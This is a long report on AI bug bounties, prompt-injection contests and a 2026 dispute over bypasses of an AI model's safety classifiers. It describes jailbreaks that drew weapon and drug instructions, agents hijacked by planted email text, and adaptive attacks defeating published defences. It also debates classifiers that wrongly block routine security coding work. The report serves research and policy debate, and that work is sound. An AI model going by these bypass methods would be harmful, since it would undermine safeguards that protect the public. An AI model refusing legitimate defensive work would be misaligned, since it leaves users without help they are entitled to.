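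This reasoning is sound for rude language but not for weapons advice, and OpenAI covers biological weapons advice in its private programme. The critic wants every developer to pay for examples of a model giving substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. According to the critic, Google does not pay for forbidden content either, and pays at most $20,000 for any AI vulnerability.

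### The rule that a hijack must work half the time

To qualify for a bounty from OpenAI, a prompt injection must succeed on at least 50 per cent of attempts. A hijack that works one time in five falls short of that threshold, but if an attacker planted it where 1,000 people's agents would read it, about 200 people would become victims. Google's 70 per cent threshold for Linux kernel exploits is easier to justify, because a failed exploit can alert the machine's owner, while a failed prompt injection may leave no sign.

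The critic called the threshold far too high, arguing that a flaw can do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. But the critic also quoted a less strict version from the detailed rules, in which OpenAI accepts unreliable exploits if the result is still high impact and the researcher can show that the success was not a fluke. Testers therefore have to judge for themselves whether a hijack that succeeds a third of the time qualifies.

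A threshold limits how much checking OpenAI's staff have to do. They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a hijack with a 1 per cent success rate work at least once. Checking many such reports would take a lot of time, and most might turn out to be mistakes.

Results near the threshold also depend on the number of attempts, which OpenAI's announcement does not specify. In ten attempts, a hijack with a true success rate of 50 per cent has a 62 per cent chance of working at least five times and so passing the test. One with a true rate of 30 per cent has a 15 per cent chance. A rule based on expected harm, meaning the success rate multiplied by the damage and the number of people exposed, would match the danger better, but testers and staff would have more to argue about.

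### The case for vetting and secrecy

OpenAI's GPT-5 terms put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the non-disclosure agreement and give no reason. The best argument for secrecy is that a published jailbreak can help people do harm. Software companies can often let the person who found a flaw publish it once they have fixed it. An AI developer may only be able to make a jailbreak less reliable, so publishing the prompt could help attackers for a long time.

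One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. In April 2025, CERT/CC published an advisory about jailbreaks that affected at least seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC rated them as low severity on their own but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get instructions for weapons, drugs or malicious software. Anyone who publishes such a prompt after one company has dealt with it exposes the other companies' customers. Longpre and colleagues say that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and attribute this partly to reporting channels that are hard to find.

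Developers have good reason to vet testers who will receive questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI invites people from its own list of trusted testers and reviews applications from others with experience in security, AI testing, or chemical and biological risk. Vetting also reduces the number of invalid reports, which are a much bigger burden for HackerOne's public programmes than for its private ones. Anthropic said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it admitted only invited testers so that it could respond to submissions promptly.

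Anthropic has also shown that a developer can accept some reports without vetting. According to the forum critic, it announced a public form in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks of its released models. To succeed, a jailbreak had to get a model to answer one biological weapons question given on the form. Anthropic promised to reply within seven days to anyone who succeeded, but did not mention payment. Publishing a single question reveals little about a developer's main worries, so a form like this could run alongside a private programme that uses the full list.

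To widen access, the critic also suggested letting applicants without a track record work in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive enough to require a non-disclosure agreement. Applicants would explain their strategy as they worked, and an AI model could grade their attempts against set criteria to save staff time. This might find talented outsiders, but the automatic graders in Anthropic's tests made mistakes, and applicants would have a strong incentive to tailor their attempts to the grader.

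### What outsiders cannot check

The agreement covers far more than dangerous material. It includes communications, so a tester whose claim OpenAI rejects apparently cannot publish the company's explanation. When Bernstein refused to pay Guninski for the qmail flaws, anyone could read the advisory and the reply and judge who was right. The public would not see a dispute over OpenAI's $50,000. SDMI put entrants who wanted their prize money in the same position in 2000, and Anthropic's current terms also bar testers from discussing most of what happens in its programme.

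If a jailbreak found in the programme also works on another company's model, the tester cannot tell that company without breaking the agreement, at least as OpenAI wrote it for GPT-5. OpenAI could warn the other company, but it does not promise to in its terms.

The forum critic read the public programme's page as showing that OpenAI had rewarded six vulnerabilities in all, with an average payment over the previous three months of $250, the minimum. These figures are one person's reading of the page at one time, and the period they cover is uncertain because the critic dated the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. The average payment on the first day of OpenAI's security bounty was more than five times the $250 average.

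The critic thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. The other possibilities were that too few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The first explanation is the hardest to accept for prompt injection, which is so difficult to prevent. The second has some support, because Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know how to report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody can test the third without seeing the rejected reports, so the critic asked developers to publish real examples of accepted and rejected submissions, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

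Developers could release other information without helping anyone make a weapon, including the number of testers, the hours they worked, the number of claims and the amount paid. Anthropic published all of these for its 2024 test. The forum critic also proposed that developers study whether their bounties make any difference to safety, since the effect might be negligible.

### The jailbreak that Anthropic marked resolved

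Confidentiality is easier to accept if developers fix what testers report. In late 2026 a researcher claimed that Anthropic had not done so. He appears to be David Kuszmar, whom CERT/CC credits with reporting the first jailbreak described in its April 2025 advisory. CERT/CC wrote then that various affected companies had changed their services to prevent that jailbreak.

In July 2026, Kuszmar (2026) described in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum several weaknesses that had let him get dangerous instructions from nearly all the major language models. The article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, urged companies to slow deployment and be more open, and called for large-scale safety research before anyone builds the models further into society.

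The later claim comes from iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), which the Greek technology site published on 5 December. It links to the IEEE Spectrum article and reports that the researcher had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market debut, which Matthews dates to 19 November, he tried one of them again and found that the same prompts still worked. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered his reports.

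The evidence for the retest is thin. It is the researcher's own account, relayed by a site that lists the author as "newsbot". The IEEE Spectrum article can't confirm it because it appeared four months earlier. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The jailbreak may also have stopped working on the 2025 models and started working again on a later one, in which case "resolved" would have been true when Anthropic wrote it.

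If the account is accurate, the failure is hard to excuse. The researcher had not reworded his prompts, and he argued that the most basic blocklist would have stopped them. To catch the problem, Anthropic would only have needed to run the reported prompts against each new model before release.

According to iGuRu.gr, output from the various models included instructions for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. The harm is probably modest, since CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity and some of this material is easy to find elsewhere. The case is not evidence against Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons, and the researcher would probably have earned nothing from Anthropic's current bounty, which covers only biological threats.

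It matters more for how far the public can trust what a developer says. The public heard about this jailbreak because the researcher was free to test it again and to talk about it. A tester under Anthropic's or OpenAI's agreement who made the same discovery would have to report it to the company and wait. Secrecy protects the public while a jailbreak still works, but it also removes much of the pressure on the company to fix it.

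Matthews reported a similar gap in software built on MCP. Researchers at the security firm Alt Security said companies had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities the firm had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, although researchers often wait for a fix before publishing, which would produce the same pattern.

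### Safe harbour and shared reporting

A developer may ban or sue people who test its models outside a bounty for breaking its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters more for AI models than for most software, because a researcher can examine a copy of Firefox without Mozilla's permission but can't test Claude or ChatGPT on the developer's servers after losing access.

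OpenAI's safe harbour covers model research that follows its own policy, which leaves OpenAI to decide what counts. Some developers may tolerate more than they promise. According to ClawdBytes' *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026), Anthropic never restricted the reporting account of a researcher who repeatedly got Claude to produce forbidden content while documenting a flaw. The researcher also claimed that Anthropic gave no substantive reply for 94 days and released a new model with the flaw during that time. Nobody has confirmed these claims. Even if they are true, other researchers cannot rely on the same leniency without a written promise.

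No company can promise protection from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues raise the problem of strict liability, where an act is illegal whatever the reason for it. Their main example is child sexual abuse material. A tester who gets a model to produce some may commit a crime by saving the output as proof. Only one of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed gave guidance on this.

They also built a common reporting system, FLARE-AI, and consulted 49 experts about it at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reporter first answers a few questions that classify the flaw, then fills in only the details relevant to that kind of flaw. Six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the standardised report or send it simultaneously to several developers, to coordinators such as CERT/CC and to public databases of AI incidents.

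This would have helped the finders of the jailbreaks in the CERT/CC advisory, who would otherwise have had to contact each company separately. Existing forms ask for quite different information. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the form from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. FLARE-AI also accepts anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 existing systems allow. Anonymity protects researchers who fear a ban, but it makes it difficult to pay them a reward or ask follow-up questions.

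A report sent to an independent coordinator would leave a dated record outside the developer's control. If the developer later called a flaw resolved, the coordinator could ask for a retest. But FLARE-AI does not require developers to respond or pay, and it would not show how many people had failed to claim a bounty. Testers in OpenAI's biology programme probably could not report their findings through it without permission, because their agreement covers those findings.

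## Prizes for hijacking AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Judging whether an AI agent has been hijacked is much easier than judging a jailbreak, for which Anthropic needed rubrics and automatic graders. A hijacked agent takes an action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the email went out. From late 2024, researchers ran contests judged this way, with hundreds or thousands of participants.

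### An action that a program can check

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest of that name that used a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote an email to the assistant's user, who then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. To win, participants had to make the assistant send an unrequested message with specified content to an address the organisers had chosen. In the hardest scenario, the message had to include a figure from one of the user's other emails. Software checked the address and content, so nobody had to decide whether the outcome was harmful.

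The challenge was to get the assistant to follow a stranger's instructions, so the message could be harmless. Participants needed no knowledge of chemistry or biology, and the organisers could publish the task and all 208,095 distinct entries.

Judging becomes harder when a contest also covers what the agent tells its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and then reply without giving the user any sign of it. A program checked the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios. In most of them, an AI model also scored the reply out of ten, and the attack counted only if the score was above seven. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

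### Three contests and their results

Gray Swan, a company that hosts public attacks on AI models, ran the 2026 contest and a larger one in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the 2025 contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports its results. The success rates below are the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

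| | LLMail-Inject, first round | Gray Swan, 2025 | Gray Swan, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $10,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | 621 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 370,724 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 3,000 | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The first round of LLMail-Inject had 40 levels, each combining one of four email scenarios, one of two language models and one of five defences. Microsoft's security response centre (MSRC) explained the defences to participants in *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) and offered $4,000 to the top team, with smaller prizes for the next three. Detectors flagged about 21,400 emails that would otherwise have made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted, roughly seven-eighths of all the emails that would have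 worked without the defences. The best two teams still beat 36 levels each, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

Microsoft then strengthened the defences, partly by blocking successful emails from the first round and rewordings of them, and offered another $6,000. In the second round, 218 new participants joined and Microsoft received 90,916 attempts on 24 levels. Nobody got past all the defences combined when the model was GPT-4o mini. Microsoft changed several defences at once, so the result does not show which change helped.

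In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs without knowing which model they faced. AI graders gave the first verdict, and government experts heard appeals. Participants could plant text in material that the agent read, or attack through the chat, which is closer to a jailbreak. They beat every model in every scenario. Planted text succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, and chat attacks in 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, with planted text succeeding 36.8 per cent of the time and chat attacks 4.2 per cent.

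The 2026 paper covers 13 models and only attacks that use planted text. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did best, which calls for some caution because staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper and several companies helped to design the scenarios. But participants saw only random names for the models, so they could not have tried less hard against a sponsor's model.

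Dziemian and colleagues also reran a sample of successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others, so they also endanger users of those models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The organisers gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, none of which worked on a closed model.

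### Fixed tests, automated search and people

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

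They tested eight of the defences with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. The next table shows results for several of these defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automated search could make up to 800 attempts on each task, learning from the failures. The second column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed for its user.

| Defence | User's tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Automated search succeeded |
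|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The search beat MELON and PIGuard most of the time, although both look perfect on the fixed test. Both defences also made the agent much less useful. The fixed test is even less informative for GPT-5 Mini, because the fixed attack never succeeded against it even without a defence, while the search succeeded 75 per cent of the time. A worthless filter on that model would therefore have shown an attack success rate of zero on the fixed test.

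Nasr and colleagues also ran a $20,000 contest in which more than 500 people attacked agents on 40 AgentDojo challenges. Participants did not know that some agents had defences. Participants and the automated search both attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. The fixed attack succeeded on none of these, the search succeeded on 69 per cent, and participants collectively succeeded on all of them. About nine combinations would have looked safe if the researchers had relied on the search.

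This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each combination while the search had one run. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would do much better. Individual participants did not clearly outperform the search. Of the three who attempted all 29 combinations, the best beat 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who hires one expert may therefore learn little more than from a good automated attack, since the advantage of a contest comes from having many people try different things.

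A few of the detailed results are odd. For one task, the published success rate against GPT-5 was 0.0 per cent with and without a filter, even though Nasr and colleagues write that participants defeated every challenge. Rounding might explain this, or the detailed figures may be based on the contest's stricter rule, under which the agent also had to finish the user's own task.

For claims of robustness, the order of the results matters more than the exact percentages. A low score on old attacks shows little more than that a defence stops those attacks. A successful automated search proves that a defence has a weakness, but a search may fail simply because it was too weak. Nasr and colleagues write that a test that finds no successful attack has only failed to prove that the defence is broken. They also recommend telling human testers about the defences, as Microsoft did in LLMail-Inject.

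Contest entries can make fixed tests harder, at least for a while. Fewer than 5 per cent of attacks in earlier tests had worked on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but 32 per cent worked when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject. In a later revision of their paper, they had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks using patterns from the contest. Without refinement, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten on GPT-5.2, so contest data can also improve automated attackers.

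### What a success rate counts

The 2025 Gray Swan contest had a reported overall success rate of 12.7 per cent per session. Its rate per attempt was about 3.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent in the 2026 paper, which counted 8,648 successes. In the later contest, participants could also try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions succeeded. The two contests used different models and scenarios, and the later one usually required attacks to stay hidden, so even the per-attempt rates do not show whether agents improved.

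Success rates also depend on who attacked which system. On one task in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, compared with 23.8 per cent when PromptGuard protected it. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it could hardly have made the model easier to hijack. More likely, better participants attacked the protected version, or people reused attacks that had worked on the unprotected one.

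Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed dividing the number of teams that beat a level by the number that tried it, a measure less affected by repeated attempts. On the hardest scenario with GPT-4o mini, 60 per cent of teams beat a text classifier, 32 per cent beat a language model that Microsoft had prompted to look for injections, and 17 per cent beat all the defences together. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 attempts before first beating the classifier and 506 before first beating the language model. These figures would matter more to someone planning an attack than the success rate across all emails, which was 0.8 per cent.

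### What Google pays for

Google runs a bounty on its real products instead of a contest. It first published criteria for rewarding reports about its AI products in October 2023 (Google, 2023). By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for such reports, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025.

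Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives Google's definition of an AI issue as one in which interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of the flaw. The reward depends on what the attack achieves and on the product. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists these maximum rewards:

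| What the attack achieves | Maximum base reward |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions, in which a flagship product does something harmful | $20,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Help with phishing, theft of a model, or manipulation of the context a model works from | $5,000 |

Google's bonuses for an especially good or original report can raise the top payment to $30,000. Flagship products include Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. Google puts AI Studio and its coding agent Jules in a lower tier, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

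Google does not pay for reports of jailbreaks, alignment problems or false statements by its models, but it asks people to report them through the feedback function inside each product. SecurityWeek quoted Google as saying that it did not think a reward programme was right for such content problems. Excluding them spares Google's staff from judging how harmful an answer is. But because the programme pays nothing for defeating Gemini's safeguards against dangerous advice, its record of payments does not show how well those safeguards work.

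SecurityWeek listed prompt injections among the exclusions. This probably refers to instructions that users type themselves, since planted text that makes Gemini act against its user would be an obvious way to cause a rogue action. Planted text that only made Gemini say something offensive might not earn a reward.

The 8.5 per cent success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro does not measure how easy these rewards are to win. Gray Swan's participants attacked the model in simulated jobs, knowing the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Google can add further defences around the model in its own products, and an outsider would have to discover how those defences work.

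### Counting successes or paying once

A contest continues after the first success, so it can measure how much harder one model is to hijack than another. If two companies had instead each offered a single reward, one for hijacking Claude Opus 4.5 and the other for hijacking Gemini 2.5 Pro, someone would have won the first after about 200 attempts and the second after about 12, at the rates in the 2026 paper. Both companies would have recorded one paid claim, and outsiders could not have told that Claude Opus 4.5 was 17 times harder to hijack.

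A bounty can estimate a rate too if the developer logs every attempt and keeps paying, as Anthropic did when it compared its classifiers.

Contests also produce null results with a known number of attempts. Nobody beat Opus in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on the model, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. By the same rule as for hours of testing, 320 failures can rule out only success rates above about 1 per cent per attempt, so an attacker with a few hundred tries could still have a good chance in a scenario that nobody beat.

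According to NIST, the American standards agency, such contests are a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their success rates as measures of security in real use. Attackers knew more than they normally would, which raises the rates, but each attack had only one turn to work, which lowers them. Success rates stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated. People were still finding or reusing working attacks at the end, so a longer contest would have produced more successes against every model.

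Scoring also affects what people do. If a leaderboard counts successes, a participant with one working technique gains most by repeating it wherever it works. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks by one person across 21 scenarios and nine models, so the 8,648 successes may represent far fewer weaknesses. A bounty normally rejects duplicates, which makes it better for counting weaknesses but worse for estimating how often attacks succeed. Microsoft gave extra points for levels that few teams had solved, which encouraged people to work on the strongest defences.

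An attack can also win a contest without being reliable, whereas OpenAI generally wants a reported hijack to work at least half the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

Contests buy a lot of testing for little money. Each Gray Swan contest offered about $86 per participant, while Anthropic's 2024 bounty paid about $520 per active tester. The lower amount probably attracts more beginners, although a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the 2026 results. A bounty can concentrate its money on a few specialists and a real product, but the group of testers is then smaller and less varied.

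Microsoft used both methods. Entries to LLMail-Inject did not count towards Microsoft's Zero Day Quest, a separate event for finding flaws in its products, because the email assistant was a simulation. The company encouraged participants to apply what they learned to the Zero Day Quest.

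## Claude Fable 5, an unclaimed bounty and two disputed bypasses, June and July 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic launched the model Claude Fable 5 and cited a bounty in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Three days later the US government restricted the model because of a much narrower bypass. Anthropic replied that other models could already do what the bypass had unlocked, and about 100 security professionals publicly agreed. The model returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards, along with a proposal for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

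### The launch on 9 June

In April, Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure companies, under an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. It restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a successor: Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went to Glasswing members, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards on, which everyone else could use.

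Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside testing organisations had also found none on long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Another partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also said that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

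The test was small by Anthropic's standards, with about a fifth of the hours estimated for the test of its 2024 prototype. By the 3/T rule, attackers who spent the same number of hours could still have had up to a 95 per cent chance of success. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how many people had taken part, what they could earn or how it had counted their hours. The institute's quick progress also suggests that the bounty testers were not the strongest available. Anthropic's earlier two-stage classifiers had likewise withstood bounty testers but not experts working separately.

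### The first disputed bypass

Within two days, the pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator, well known for jailbreaking new models, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny also released what was supposedly the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to its model.

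Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, perhaps because Opus 4.8 had taken over, and the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic argued that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had worn down the model's own refusals, but the separate classifiers were still running. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to produce dangerous material.

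Pliny probably did have a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since the training that makes a model refuse is also a safeguard. Anthropic's real objection was that the bypass was not serious, which may well be true. But only Anthropic had the usage records and could tell which model had written each answer, so outsiders had to decide whether to trust some screenshots or the company's account.

Figures from a rival, 0DIN, are more informative. 0DIN runs a bounty for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems, and tries every jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model. Its report *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) said that 11 of them had worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. That looks like progress, though 0DIN expected the count to rise because its testing ended when Anthropic withdrew the model. Hall did not say how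 large the catalogue was or what the 11 jailbreaks had produced.

The 11 successes may not contradict the partner's test, in which 30 public techniques failed. The partner asked only about cyberattacks, one of the subjects the classifiers cover. A jailbreak on a subject they don't cover has to beat only the model's refusals. 0DIN also sells a tool for scanning AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about jailbreaks. Its article blamed Pliny's post for the government's action, but Anthropic and the press traced it to Amazon.

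### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* bases its account on unnamed officials and a source close to Anthropic. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made one of the calls.

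Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. By Anthropic's account, the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export control order barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

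The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

### The arguments over the report

Within hours, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which described the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent narrow jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases of the most advanced models. It said it supported a power to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

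Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and did not describe its method. The task would have been much easier if, for example, it had pointed the weaker models to the faulty lines instead of having them search a whole program.

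The administration has argued its case mostly through unnamed sources. One told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said that other models were less dangerous than Mythos, and that any model at least as dangerous would have to go through the administration so that the government could first make sure its own defences were ready. Anthropic itself had kept the first model of this class from the public in April. Officials had some reason to want a pause, since they heard two days after a general release that the model's safeguards had failed and couldn't quickly assess the claim.

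The order itself is harder to defend. It gave no details of the concern and used export law to deal with a safeguard problem. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released without cyber safeguards to organisations it trusted, so a bypass of Fable 5's classifiers was no reason to restrict Mythos 5. The official's explanation would apply to both models, but it is a reason to control powerful models however well their safeguards work. Christopher Padilla, a former head of American export administration, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

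Amazon's own argument is almost undocumented. Its spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon does not share those conversations. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it had first told Anthropic. If Amazon went to the government before Anthropic had time to respond, it broke with normal practice for reporting flaws. But that might have been reasonable if Amazon believed millions of people could misuse the model that day.

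Katie Moussouris, who had run Microsoft's bounties and now heads the consultancy Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, in a passage from The Atlantic quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She disputed that it showed a bypass, because the model had produced repaired code and help with testing the repairs, which defenders need every day. She predicted that any attempt to stop this would only make the model worse at defence, and that attackers would lose little because foreign and openly available models would match Fable 5 within months.

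Moussouris's account differs from Anthropic's on one point. Anthropic said in June that the vulnerabilities were already known, but she wrote that the researchers had also used new code with deliberately planted flaws. A model may recognise a known flaw from its training data, but it has to analyse new code to find a planted one. The planted flaws were therefore the better test of what Fable 5 could do, though Anthropic's later tests suggest weaker models could do it too.

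Moussouris and Anthropic also described the most alarming output differently. She wrote of scripts that test repairs, and Anthropic of code that demonstrates how to exploit a vulnerability. These may well be the same thing, because the surest way to test a repair is to try to exploit the flaw again. Anthropic called this routine defensive work. But in a post after the model's return, it listed exploit development among the activities it meant Fable 5 to block, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that policy, the classifiers failed to block output that they should have stopped, even if any small model could have produced it.

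Alex Stamos, who once ran security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, signed by about 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe. According to Kahn, the signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are very good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good". They also named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models that could do much the same code review. That supports Anthropic's tests, although Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report and were relying on their experience with other models.

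### The price of the repair

Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said that it blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If it missed 1 per cent, and each try were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through lack the detail a cyberattacker would need. It added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the new safeguards and the old ones, which Amazon had got past, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

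Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris thought this confirmed her prediction. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that defenders do this work every day. She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so the new classifier hurts those that most need help. She also expected other American developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid export controls of their own.

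Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this counts every trigger, including correct ones, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. Some users could still have a much higher rate than the average. If one user in twenty worked in security and set off the classifier in every session, while nobody else ever did, the average would still be 5 per cent. Biologists probably fared worse, because at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not given a figure for how much the July classifier increased false alarms.

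Moussouris compared Fable 5 with the 2024 prototype, which Anthropic itself had called impractical. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prototype refused whatever it flagged, while people blocked by Fable 5 still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Her better argument is that a company under pressure will tend to block too much, because officials and the press notice a bypass, while a developer who gets weaker help with a bug rarely makes the news.

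### Universal claims and narrow findings

Amazon's finding was consistent with the bounty result. Anthropic had claimed that testers found no universal jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers had not found one either. The bounty result did not measure how many narrow bypasses existed or how serious one could be. Anthropic did not publish how many narrower bypasses the bounty testers had found, or say whether it would have paid for them.

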